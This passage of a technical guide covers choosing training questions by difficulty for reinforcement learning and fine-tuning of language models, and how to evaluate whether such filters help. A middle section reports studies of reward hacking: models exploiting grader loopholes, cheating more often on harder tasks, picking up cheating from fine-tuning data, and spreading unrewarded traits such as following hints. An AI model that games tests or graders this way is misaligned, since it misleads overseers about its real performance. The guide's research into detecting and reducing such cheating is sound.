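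This agrees with the results of Nguyen and colleagues more than it may seem to. The training curves here cover about 450 steps, and their models trained on hard questions had also lost little after 512 steps. The damage was clearer in runs up to four times as long.

#### How the review works

The review method keeps a queue of mastered questions:

1. When all eight rollouts on a new question are correct, add the question to the queue with a probability of 25%.
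2. At every fifth training step, take 10% of the batch from the front of the queue and generate new rollouts.
3. If all eight are correct again, remove the question. Otherwise, train on it as usual and put it at the back of the queue.

Reviews make up about 2% of the training questions and 3% of the running time. Qin and colleagues compared the queue with two simpler ways of using the same 2%.

| Training | Average of eight tests |
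|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.88 |
| GRPO | 60.25 |
| GRPO, reviewing random mastered questions | 62.40 |
| GRPO, reviewing any earlier questions at random | 62.92 |
| GRPO with the queue | 64.06 |

Random review of earlier questions gave 70% of the improvement. Limiting it to questions the model had mastered did no better, so most of the benefit doesn't seem to depend on knowing which questions those are. When reviews rose from 4% to 10% of training, the average fell from 63.19 to 62.83, perhaps because the reviews displaced new questions.

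Three repeats with the queue gave almost identical averages, from 64.16 to 64.21. The researchers did not repeat the ordinary GRPO run, so an unusually low baseline score may account for part of the gain. More than half of the gain comes from two of the eight tests, WeMath and MathVision.

Even after two passes through the data, ordinary GRPO reached only 49.7% on the validation questions, compared with 53.9% after one pass with review.

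### How far learning transfers between difficulty levels

Dropping easy questions from training would do no harm if everything a model learned from hard questions also helped with easy ones. Studies disagree about how much learning transfers from hard questions to easy ones, and from easy to hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, trace much of the disagreement to how researchers measure difficulty.

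Hase and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard tests as training on hard data. Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that language models fine-tuned on easy problems did not necessarily improve on harder ones. They also found that reward models, which score answers instead of writing them, could transfer from easy problems to hard ones. Ding and colleagues (2024) found in *Easy2Hard-Bench* that results were best when training and test questions were about equally difficult.

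| Study | Source of the difficulty ratings | Training | Better training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | People and models | SFT, examples in the prompt, or a small classifier on the model's internal activity | Easy is nearly as good as hard |
| Sun and colleagues | People | Reinforcement learning | Easy alone can beat the full set |
| Ding and colleagues | People and models | SFT | Similar in difficulty to the test |
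| Pikus and colleagues | The pass rate of the model being trained | Reinforcement learning | Hardest |

Human ratings of difficulty include school grade, the number of reasoning steps and an expert's judgement. If such ratings were unrelated to what a model finds hard, the "easy" and "hard" sets would have the same distribution of pass rates. Training on either would then work equally well, and a researcher could mistake this for transfer between difficulty levels.

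Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty are often nearly unrelated to a difficulty score based on model results. They compared the two using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. For the number of reasoning steps, the correlation was 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. For answer length, it was 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

#### Difficulty according to thousands of models

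To get their own score, they collected published results from between 4,354 and 5,870 language models on each of six datasets. They then fitted a formula that educational testers use for students and exam questions:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If β is 2, a model with ability 0 has a 12% chance of answering correctly and a model with ability 4 has an 88% chance. When every model answers every question, ranking questions by β gives the same order as ranking them by how many models got each one wrong.

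The formula's difficulty rating differs from the pass rate in a training filter, which comes from many attempts by one model. The base model always fails Question E, but most models might solve it, in which case the formula would rate it easy and the filter would rate it among the hardest. A wrong answer key makes a question look hard by either measure.

Kordi and colleagues split each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty. They trained a model on one group at a time with SFT and tested it on the other nine. The results were broadly similar across seven Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

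Transfer was weak in both directions. Models usually improved most on groups close in difficulty to the training group, and less as the gap grew. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups, but its performance fell quickly as difficulty rose past the middle of the range. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest groups left the model worse at easy questions than before. There were exceptions on GSM8K, where Qwen models transferred moderately well, while Llama models gained almost nothing on most groups.

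Some of the groups are small. MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, has only 756 questions, so each model trained on about 76 of them, and one question was worth 1.3 points in each test. The MMLU-Pro groups had about 1,200 questions each, so sample size does not explain the pattern there. Each model also trained on only one difficulty level, so the experiment shows the risk of using a very narrow band but doesn't test the wider mixtures that most filters produce.

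#### Transfer in SFT and RLVR

The results may not carry over to RLVR. In Qin and colleagues' validation results, training on a set of hard questions improved performance at nearly every difficulty level. They based the difficulty levels on the starting model and used a much larger training set, so the two experiments differ in more than the training method.

SFT may also change a model more. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether they could predict a trained model's output from a linear approximation around its starting weights. The approximation works well only if training has mostly adjusted how the model uses what it already represents. The KL divergence between the real and predicted outputs was 0.042 for a model trained from Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, and 17.9 for one trained from the same base model with SFT. These were publicly released models with different training data, so the training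 method is not the only possible cause, but the gap was similarly large in another model family.

A developer using SFT therefore has more reason to train on the full range of questions that users will ask. Testing only on hard questions would not reveal the losses that Kordi and colleagues found on easy ones.

### The Matthew effect

A model's average pass rate can rise while the hardest questions stay unsolved. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, examined the 30 questions of AIME 2025 during RLVR training of Olmo 3 7B. The hard group contained every question that the starting model failed in all 32 attempts, and the remaining questions were split equally into a medium group and an easy group. The average pass rates started at 0% for the hard group, 3.8% for the medium group and 22.7% for the easy group.

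Most of the gain came from the easy group of questions, which the model went from solving sometimes to solving most of the time. At the end of training, it still failed most of the hard questions in all 32 attempts. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the biblical saying that those who have will receive more. In the results from Pikus and colleagues, the range of problems the model could solve grew by a similarly small amount, one AIME problem.

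One simple explanation is that GRPO needs correct attempts. In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 87% for a training question with a 22.7% pass rate, but only 27% for one with a 3.8% pass rate. The model improves first on questions it already sometimes solves, which makes later successes on them more frequent. Nguyen and colleagues also found that easier questions produced larger gradients, so these questions influence each update more when the training set is mixed.

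*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested how much these rare successes matter. In its experiments, the model had to learn to switch its behaviour after two failures, and the researchers varied how often the earlier training text showed that switch. The best predictor of whether a run would learn the switch was the expected number of successful groups (each group's chance of success, summed over the whole run), which predicted better than the number of problems or attempts. With a larger training budget, the model could learn a switch that it had never learned with the normal one.

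On this account, a filter can reduce the Matthew effect by giving hard questions more chances. One pass through the example pool uses 10,000 groups of eight answers and produces about 854 successful groups on questions with a 10% pass rate. If the developer instead uses all 10,000 groups on questions with one to four correct answers out of eight, the model sees each of these questions about 3.6 times. At the starting pass rates, this produces about 1,770 successful groups on the 10% questions, roughly twice as many.

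Extra attempts may help only up to a point. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues that gave models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, the model could solve only 0–1% of the problems after reinforcement learning that it could not solve before. Noukhovitch proposes Never Give Up, a method aimed specifically at hard problems, and applies it to mathematics and programming.

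### Keeping the mix balanced

The simplest protection against forgetting is to keep some easy questions in training. In RLVR, these questions provide more signal when the model starts to forget them. If a question's pass rate falls from 95% to 70%, the chance that a group of eight rollouts includes both correct and incorrect answers rises from 34% to 94%. However, most rollouts on easy questions are wasted while the model still reliably solves them. SFT doesn't adjust automatically in this way, but mixing in a small share of old data can still help, as it did in Sheikh's experiments.

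A fixed quota sets the share of each difficulty level in advance. Suppose the developer wants 20% easy questions, 60% with a pass rate near one half and 20% hard. These levels make up 50%, 30% and 15% of the example pool, with the never-solved questions left out. Each level's weight is its quota divided by its original share, which gives 0.4, 2 and 1.33.

If the developer knew the true pass rates, 1,000 questions chosen this way would give about 777 mixed groups at the start. If training raised the three pass rates to 99%, 90% and 40%, that number would fall to 554, because most of the set would have become easy. The quota would also lower the share of arithmetic questions from 60% to 51%. A developer who wants to preserve the mix of topics would also need to set quotas for topics.

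Quotas are most useful when the developer knows what users will ask. The original pool may not match this, since it often reflects which questions were easy to collect. If users mostly ask hard counting questions, a filter that selects more of them brings the training mix closer to what users ask.

A developer can reduce the influence of easy questions instead of dropping them. *F-GRPO* (2026) does this by scaling down the advantages on questions the model usually solves. With eight rollouts per question, it reached a pass@256 of 52.6 on AIME 2025, compared with 49.5 for ordinary GRPO with 32 rollouts. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, F-GRPO scored 75.7 and GRPO scored 71.4. The group sizes also differed, so the weighting may not explain all of the improvement.

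The exact prompt weights do not always matter. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared several weighting schemes on MATH with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model started at 38%, and every scheme raised it to between 53% and 56%.

Remeasuring difficulty during training keeps the selection up to date but does not necessarily protect old skills. AdaRFT, the method in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025), adjusts question difficulty according to the model's recent rewards, so the questions get harder as the model improves. If the model forgets how to answer an easy question, its rewards on harder ones may not show the loss.

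Dynamic sampling can similarly miss forgotten questions, because it detects forgetting only when the model attempts a question again. With 123,000 questions and 256 per step, one pass takes about 480 steps. This delay may be why the review queue also helped DAPO, which uses dynamic sampling. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, adding the queue raised DAPO's average from 61.02 to 64.46 and that of VCRL, a method that selects questions with varied results, from 63.42 to 64.96.

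A developer who filters once before RLVR can reasonably rank questions within each topic and reserve about 2% of training for random questions from the original pool. These questions need no difficulty labels, and a falling pass rate on them is an early warning of forgetting. The 2% figure is only a starting point, because Qin and colleagues had the model review questions it had already trained on, not questions that a filter had removed.

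## Hard questions, shortcuts and reward hacking

A model's pass rate on hard questions can rise because the model is reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting the grader or the task setup rather than doing the task. The problem whose answer was 40 was a mild case, since the model earned full reward for a bare number with no reasoning. In programming, a model may pass the tests without writing a working program. Even an accidental grader error becomes a shortcut once the model learns to produce the answers that trigger it.

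### Why shortcuts matter more on hard questions

GRPO reinforces every attempt that earns a reward, honest or not. If a model solves a question honestly in a share h of its attempts, and takes a shortcut that the grader accepts in a share s, then

shortcuts' share of rewarded attempts = s / (s + h)

| Attempts that solve the question honestly | Shortcuts' share, if 1% of attempts are shortcuts | Shortcuts' share, if 0.1% are shortcuts |
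|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

If a model takes a rewarded shortcut in 1% of its attempts at any question, shortcuts make up about 2% of the rewarded attempts on a question it solves honestly 50% of the time, and 50% of the rewarded attempts on a question it solves honestly 1% of the time. The share is larger on the harder question only because the model solves it honestly less often.

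The scoring adds to the effect. In a group of eight with four honest solutions and one shortcut, the shortcut scores +0.77 and receives a fifth of the total positive score. If the shortcut is the only success, it scores +2.65 and receives the entire positive score. The model also has more to gain on a hard question. A shortcut that always worked would raise the pass rate from 95% to 100% on an easy question, but from 1% to 100% on a hard one.

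Suppose 1% of attempts at every question in the example pool are shortcuts, in addition to the honest successes. After eight attempts per question, three ways of choosing a training set give these shares at the start of training.

| Selection | Shortcuts' share of rewarded attempts |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.5% |
| 1 to 4 right out of 8 | 2.7% |
| Hardest 1,000 | 14% |

Requiring at least one success removes about 461 of the 500 questions that the model never solves without a shortcut. The other 39 or so stay in because a shortcut worked at least once, and training on them rewards only shortcuts.

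The calculation assumes that shortcuts are equally common at every level of difficulty. If they are rarer on hard questions, the danger is smaller, but they would have to be 50 times rarer to keep their share at 2% on a question the model solves 1% of the time.

### Training on easier and harder sets

The most direct evidence comes from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems, in an environment with a loophole that let the model earn full reward without solving the problem. Nothing in the prompt suggested cheating. Each run lasted 400 steps, with 16 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem.

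The hard training set contained medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and the model started with a 20% success rate on it. Wong and colleagues then added easier problems to make a medium set (38%) and an easy set (49%), keeping all three the same size. They ran each setting ten times, each time with the data in a different order.

Without monitoring, all ten runs on the hard set eventually hacked, compared with six of ten on the easy set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. When Wong and colleagues closed the loophole and tested the trained models on the same problems, those trained on the easy set scored about four points higher, even among runs that had hacked.

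They also continued the easy runs to 800 steps, and the hacking rate hardly changed. This suggests that the easier problems did more than delay the hacking, although the hard runs were not extended for comparison.

Ten runs per setting is a small sample. If difficulty made no difference, all four clean runs would still fall in the same group about 9% of the time. The statistical evidence for a difference in timing is much stronger.

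The definition of hacking may explain part of the gap. A run counted as hacking once exploits outnumbered correct answers during training, or once accuracy collapsed. At the starting success rates, exploits would need to exceed 20% of attempts on the hard set but 49% on the easy set to outnumber correct answers, so the same exploit rate could count as hacking only on the hard set. This difference matters less if exploits usually become dominant once they appear in a run.

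The sets also don't match the ones a pass-rate filter would produce. The "easy" set, at 49%, is close to the middle of the usual 20–80% band. The hard set, at 20%, is easier than the hardest 1,000 questions in the example pool, which the model solves honestly about 6% of the time. The experiment is therefore best read as comparing a middling set with a fairly hard one. Hardest-first selection could carry a greater risk, but the experiment didn't test questions that hard. It also covers only one small model and one programming environment.

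### Cheating at test time

Difficulty could increase cheating in two ways. A model might cheat more on hard tasks even without further training, or training on hard questions might teach it to cheat, including on other tasks. The counts from Wong and colleagues mix these effects because they come from the training problems.

Two benchmarks measure how difficulty affects hacking in models that are no longer training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models access to files that contained planted opportunities to cheat, and software recorded whether the models used them. The tasks were Wordle (a word-guessing game), the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty. Each model played ten games at each level of each task, for 750 games in total. The hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and tasks.

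With ten games per level, one game changes a model's rate by ten percentage points. Harder games may also give a model more time to find the planted files, since a Tower of Hanoi with more disks takes more moves. That explanation doesn't fit Wordle, which Roth and colleagues made harder by allowing fewer guesses.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on longer tasks, such as building a data pipeline or tracing a fault through server logs. Each task had a standard and a hard version with the same opportunities to cheat. The hard versions had more data, misleading material, tighter limits on time and memory, and extra hidden checks. The cheating rate rose for all 13 models, including these six:

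| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be chance, but a rise in all 13 models is very unlikely to be.

Task length may explain some of the increase. A typical honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, so a model had nearly twice as many chances to cheat. Longer tasks alone could explain why o3's cheating rate rose by a factor of 1.7, but it is harder for them to explain GPT-4o's increase, which was more than fourfold.

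These results suggest that shortcuts are more common on hard questions, whereas the calculation above assumed they were equally common on all questions. If a model solves a question in 1% of attempts and its shortcut rate rises from 1% to 2%, shortcuts would go from half of the rewarded attempts to two thirds.

They do not show that hard training questions make a model cheat more. Thaman reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned mainly through reinforcement learning, cheated far more than DeepSeek-V3, which shares its original pretraining. The two models differ in everything that came after pretraining, so the comparison links training to cheating but does not test the effect of question difficulty.

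### When harder problems are harder to cheat on

A hard problem can also make cheating more difficult. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on an arithmetic puzzle with a loophole in its tests, then looked for cheating on two sets of programming problems not used in training, HumanEval and the harder LeetCode. The table shows how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats, as judged by a language model.

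| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

Khalifa and colleagues suggest that cheating was harder to succeed at on the LeetCode problems. Their measure is almost the same as the shortcut share above, so we can use the formula to work out how large the effect must have been. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced about 0.61 cheats for each passing solution that didn't cheat on HumanEval, and 0.16 on LeetCode. The ratio fell by a factor of nearly four, even though honest solutions were presumably rarer on LeetCode too.

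This is a counterexample to the idea that harder problems always reward more cheating, but the two benchmarks it compares differ in other ways besides difficulty, such as the form of their tests. In Thaman's tasks, the opportunities to cheat stayed the same. A developer therefore needs to know whether the harder questions in a pool also have graders that are harder to fool. A longer mathematics problem checked by the same program probably does not, while a programming problem with many more hidden tests might.

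*Countdown-Code* also shows how shortcuts can enter supervised fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions to the puzzle from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of those were cheats, which o4-mini sometimes produced when it could not find a real solution.

Six of eight models did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. After SFT on the o4-mini solutions, two of those six cheated in more than 80% of attempts at their peak during later reinforcement learning. Others barely changed, so a small number of bad examples is dangerous for some models but not all.

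In a separate test with 2,000 solutions, three smaller models also began to cheat sooner when 10% or 20% of the solutions were cheats than when 5% were. A developer who collects a stronger model's solutions only for the hardest questions could raise the proportion of cheats without noticing, because the stronger model is least likely to find an honest solution to those questions.

### Other habits that selection can reward

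Training can accidentally reinforce lucky guesses as well as cheating. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess correctly a quarter of the time. If it knows the answer in 90% of attempts and guesses in the rest, lucky guesses make up about 3% of its correct answers. If it knows the answer to a harder question in only 10% of attempts, they make up 69%, so training on that question would mostly reinforce whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess.

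Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general formula for such side effects, borrowed from evolutionary biology. A trait is any measurable property of an answer, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. If z is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before, then

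change in the average amount of the trait = Cov(ω, z)

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait become more likely. For example, if 30% of answers agree with the user and a training step makes each of them 1.1 times as likely, agreement rises by three percentage points. The trait spreads if it tends to appear in the answers that earn reward, even if the reward doesn't measure it.

The training questions affect which answers earn reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with four options, and added a hint to each question suggesting one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right and ran each setting three times, with 1,600 questions per run.

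When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the hint had almost no effect on its answers. This makes sense, since a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess among four options.

The experiment did not use a difficulty filter, but it suggests that one could help a developer. Suppose half the hints in a pool are right, and the model succeeds on 80% of its attempts when the hint is right and 40% when it is wrong. Nearly all the questions it fails eight times in a row will have wrong hints. Training on the full pool could teach the model to follow hints, while training only on those failed questions would teach it to ignore hints, including good ones. More generally, selecting by failure favours questions on which the model's existing habits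 don't work.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer could use such measurements to check whether a trait spreads faster when a model trains on the filtered set than on the original pool.

### Reducing the risk

The developer should fix the grader before measuring pass rates, because shortcuts distort which questions are selected as well as the training itself. A shortcut that often works can put a question the model cannot solve in the middle band of pass rates, just as a lenient grader can.

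Thaman tested several repairs together, including stricter checks on answer format, protected grading files and less access to files the task did not need. The repairs lowered the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman tested finished models, but the same repairs would remove rewards for cheating during training.

Repairs that remove most shortcuts still leave hard questions vulnerable to reward hacking. If only 0.1% of attempts still use a shortcut, those attempts make up 9% of the rewarded ones on a question the model solves 1% of the time. That share is higher than the 2% on a question of medium difficulty before the repair.

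Someone should therefore read rewarded attempts on questions with low pass rates. In the example pool with 1% shortcuts, about 700 questions would have exactly one success in eight attempts. A sample of 100 of those successes would include about 13 shortcuts, compared with one or two in a sample of 100 from all rewarded attempts. Whoever reads them should check what the model did as well as how it explained itself, because Thaman found no explicit rationale for the shortcut in 28% of the cheating cases with visible reasoning.

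For SFT, checking the solutions for cheating once before training may be enough. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the o4-mini solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated throughout later reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any remedy they tried. Warning the model not to cheat worked less well. The stricter of two warnings stopped most of the cheating, but honest success also fell to zero.

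Adding questions that the model can solve gives genuine solutions more weight in training. Replacing half of the hardest 1,000 questions with ones the model solves half the time would lower the shortcuts' share of rewarded attempts from 14% to about 3%. Wong and colleagues' result supports this remedy, since their easier sets were mixtures of this kind. Questions that the model always gets right would not help in the same way, because a group of attempts that are all correct gives no learning signal.

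However, the mixture does not change what earns reward on the remaining hard questions. A model could learn to honestly solve the questions it can and cheat on the rest, so the developer still needs to read the model's successful responses to the hard ones.

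## Testing whether the filter helped

To find out whether the filter helped, the developer has to train on other selections from the same pool and compare the results. If a model scores higher after training on the filtered set, the training worked, but a random set from the pool might have worked just as well.

### A fair comparison

With the example pool and room for 1,000 questions, the developer could train a separate copy of the base model on each of these sets:

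- the 1,000 questions that the filter selects
- 1,000 questions chosen at random
- 1,000 questions from a middle band, such as two to six right out of eight
- the whole pool of 10,000

Every run should have the same number of training steps. Suppose each lasts 500 GRPO steps, with 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question. The model would train on each question about 32 times with a filtered set of 1,000 questions, but about three times with the whole pool. The filtered set therefore differs from the pool in repetition as well as difficulty. The random set has the same repetition as the filtered set, so comparing the two is the best test of the selection. If the filter also changed the mix of topics, a second random set with the filtered set's topic proportions would show how much of the gain came from the change in topics.

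In SFT, the developer should also match the number of training tokens, because hard questions tend to have longer solutions.

Random selection is a strong baseline. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned two models on parts of three multiple-choice datasets. They ranked the examples by five measures of difficulty, none of them a pass rate, and trained on the hardest 1% to 75%. Random sets of the same size often worked as well or better. The hard sets also covered the range of questions less evenly, and sets with poorer coverage tended to give lower accuracy (rank correlations of −0.71 to −0.90). Some of that correlation may only reflect set size, since larger sets cover more questions and also produce better models.

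#### Counting the cost of the filter

Measuring the example pool takes 80,000 rollouts, and each 500-step run takes 256,000. The filter therefore adds 31% to the rollouts for one run. With the same total number of rollouts, the developer could train on the random set for 656 steps.

One long run on the random set can cover both comparisons. The developer tests the model at step 500 to compare at equal steps, and again at step 656 to compare at equal rollouts. This works if the learning rate stays constant. If the learning rate falls towards the end of a run, the developer needs a separate run for each length. A developer who will reuse the measured pass rates in several projects can divide the compute used to measure them among those projects.

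Counting the compute used for selection can change the result. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) cites earlier work in which common selection methods did worse than random selection once this compute was included. However, the paper's own method beat random selection by an average of two points with less compute when choosing hundreds of thousands of examples or more. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) cites other studies in which elaborate methods did not consistently beat random selection.

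#### Repeating the runs

The same recipe can give different results when only the random seed changes. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a new variant using three seeds. On AIME, the variant's pass@1 was one point higher with the seed from the main experiment, but slightly lower with each of the other two. Its pass@256 was 2.3 to 4.4 points higher with all three. Someone who saw only the main experiment would have concluded that the variant improved both metrics.

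If s is the standard deviation between seeds and d is the difference the developer wants to detect, a standard formula gives the number of runs for each training set:

runs ≈ 15.7 × (s/d)²

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own majority answers with three seeds. Its accuracy on 60 AIME problems changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points, a standard deviation of 2.4. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about four runs per training set. A 3-point difference requires about ten, and a 2-point difference about 23. An average over many tests should vary less, so developers should measure the spread on their own tests.

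Few developers can do 23 runs on each of four sets. With a small budget, it makes sense to repeat the filtered and random sets first, and to treat a difference of a point or two as inconclusive.

#### Equal testing conditions

At test time, all the models need the same prompts, token limit, temperature and number of attempts. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that several published gains from RLVR shrank or disappeared under matched conditions.

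In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, for example, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) retested a method that had beaten plain repeated sampling by first suggesting ideas to the model. In the earlier comparison, plain sampling had used settings that limited the variety of its answers. When the researchers loosened those settings for both methods, the advantage largely disappeared.

### Regression to the mean

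When questions are sorted by pass rate, each group's average score can also change on a retest without any training, an effect called regression to the mean. If a model fails a question in all eight attempts, the question may be hard, but the model may also have been unlucky. The bad luck usually doesn't repeat on new attempts, so the average score on these questions rises. The average on questions with perfect scores falls for the same reason.

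Here is what to expect if the unchanged base model attempts every question in the example pool another eight times.

| First eight attempts | Questions | Average score on fresh attempts | Questions that seem to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None right | 1,157 | 6% | 379 now have a success |
| All right | 3,329 | 95% | 1,128 now have a failure |

Comparing the first set of attempts with attempts made after training would make the rise from 0% to 6% look like learning and the fall from 100% to 95% look like forgetting, even if training had done nothing.

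The developer can avoid this by using one set of attempts to sort the questions and another to measure the starting score. If the zero-pass questions average 6% on the second set and 15% after training, the gain is nine points rather than the 15 measured from zero. The developer needs the second set only for the test questions. Eight more attempts at each of 1,000 test questions would take 8,000 rollouts.

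More attempts per question reduce regression to the mean but do not remove it. Labiad and colleagues collected 1,000 mathematics problems that a model had failed 128 times in a row. In another 128 attempts at each, the same model solved about 19.5% of them at least once. Its average pass rate was only about 0.2%, so regression hardly affected pass@1 but made about a fifth of the problems look newly solved.

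Labiad and colleagues avoided overstating their gain by measuring their baseline with fresh attempts. They trained a small model to suggest approaches to the larger one, which raised the share of problems solved within 128 attempts from 19.0% to 39.2%. The gain would have looked about twice as large if they had used the filter's score of zero as the baseline.

Changes between released models can show the same pattern. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, using ten attempts per question. Of the 454 questions that Llama 3 answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Of the 187 it answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. Cacioli attributes part of this to regression to the mean. The analysis also left out questions that both models always failed or always passed, so any remaining question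 that Llama 3 always failed had to have a higher score with Llama 3.1.

#### An apparent loss that nearly disappeared

The SkillsBench benchmark tests whether written instructions, called skills, help AI agents with computer tasks. Each agent attempts each task up to three times with the instructions and up to three without. The results seemed to show that instructions harmed agents that were already doing well.

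Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, checked this by holding out some attempts and using the rest to select combinations of agent and task with a success rate of at least 80% without instructions. On the attempts used for selection, adding instructions lowered the success rate by 16.1 points. On the held-out attempts, it lowered the rate by 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4.0 to a rise of 3.1.

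Luck explains most of the difference. An agent with a true success rate of 70% will succeed three times in a row 34% of the time. If it is selected for that perfect score, any later failure will look like a decline.

Zhang and Long picked combinations that appeared to get worse. These fell by 56.2 points on the original attempts and by 9.9 points on the held-out ones. The interval for the held-out drop excludes zero, so some of these losses may be real.

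Zhang and Long also shuffled the "with" and "without" labels within each combination, which removes any real effect of the instructions. A rule that withheld instructions from agents with high scores still seemed to gain 4.5 points. With the true labels, the same rule seemed to gain 2.9 points, but only 0.1 on held-out attempts. A developer can run a similar check by shuffling the "before" and "after" labels on each question's attempts. If the analysis still finds learning and forgetting, those results come from noise.

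### Which gained and lost questions are real

An average can hide large changes on individual questions. Xu and colleagues trained a model on its own correct solutions and raised its average accuracy by 5.6 points, but 106 of 1,163 problems went from mostly solved to mostly failed. In comparable tests of an untrained copy, the median number of problems that changed this way was eight.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, use an exact test for such changes. Suppose a model attempts a question 256 times before training and 256 times after. It succeeds c times before and never after. If its true pass rate has not changed, the c successes are equally likely to fall anywhere among the 512 attempts. The probability that they all fall in the first half is

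P(c) = C(256, c) / C(512, c)

| Successes before training | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 7 | 0.7% |

The values are close to (1/2)ᶜ because each success has about an even chance of falling in either half. They are slightly lower because each success uses up a place. Once the first success has fallen in the first half, only 255 of the remaining 511 places are in that half.

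Losing a question is therefore little evidence of a real decline if the model had succeeded on it only once, but fairly good evidence if it had succeeded five times. The same test applies to gained questions. With eight attempts before and eight after, the developer replaces 256 and 512 with 8 and 16. Four successes followed by none then have a probability of 3.8%.

These probabilities apply to one question at a time. Across hundreds of questions, some large changes will occur by luck. Comparing the number of gains with the number of losses is a useful check, since an unchanged model should produce roughly equal numbers of each.

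Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH for 20 epochs and tested it on 976 questions from three other sets. After training, the model failed every attempt at 152 questions that it had solved at least once before, and it solved 38 that it had never solved. Counting only questions that went from at least five successes to none, or from none to at least five, it lost 32 and gained three. Noise alone would be very unlikely to produce such an imbalance, although this was a single training run.

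#### Testing an untrained copy

The developer can also measure the noise directly by running the untrained model through the same tests twice. When Xu and colleagues did this with 128 attempts per problem, the model's second run solved seven of the 25 AIME problems it had failed to solve in the first, with one successful attempt on each.

Requiring two successes removed all seven, but 5.8% of unsolved problems still counted as gained across 110 comparisons between evaluations of the same untrained model. Xu and colleagues instead combined 11 evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem, then used an exact test that corrects for the number of problems tested. With this method, they found no false gains when they treated each untrained evaluation in turn as the "trained" model.

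Single answers at temperature 0 are a poor substitute for repeated attempts. On 200 MATH-500 problems, the untrained model seemed to lose the ability to solve nine and gain the ability to solve six, mostly because the server processed requests in batches, which can slightly change the computation. In Cacioli's comparison of the two Llama models, single answers missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes they showed were not reliable.

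### What to report

The main results should come from a random, unfiltered test set. A test set of 1,000 questions like those in the example pool would include about 116 that the base model fails all eight times, 333 that it always gets right, and 551 in between. Separate scores for these three groups would show whether gains on hard questions came with losses on easy ones. About 30 of the 116 would have wrong answer keys, so someone should check all 116 keys before testing.

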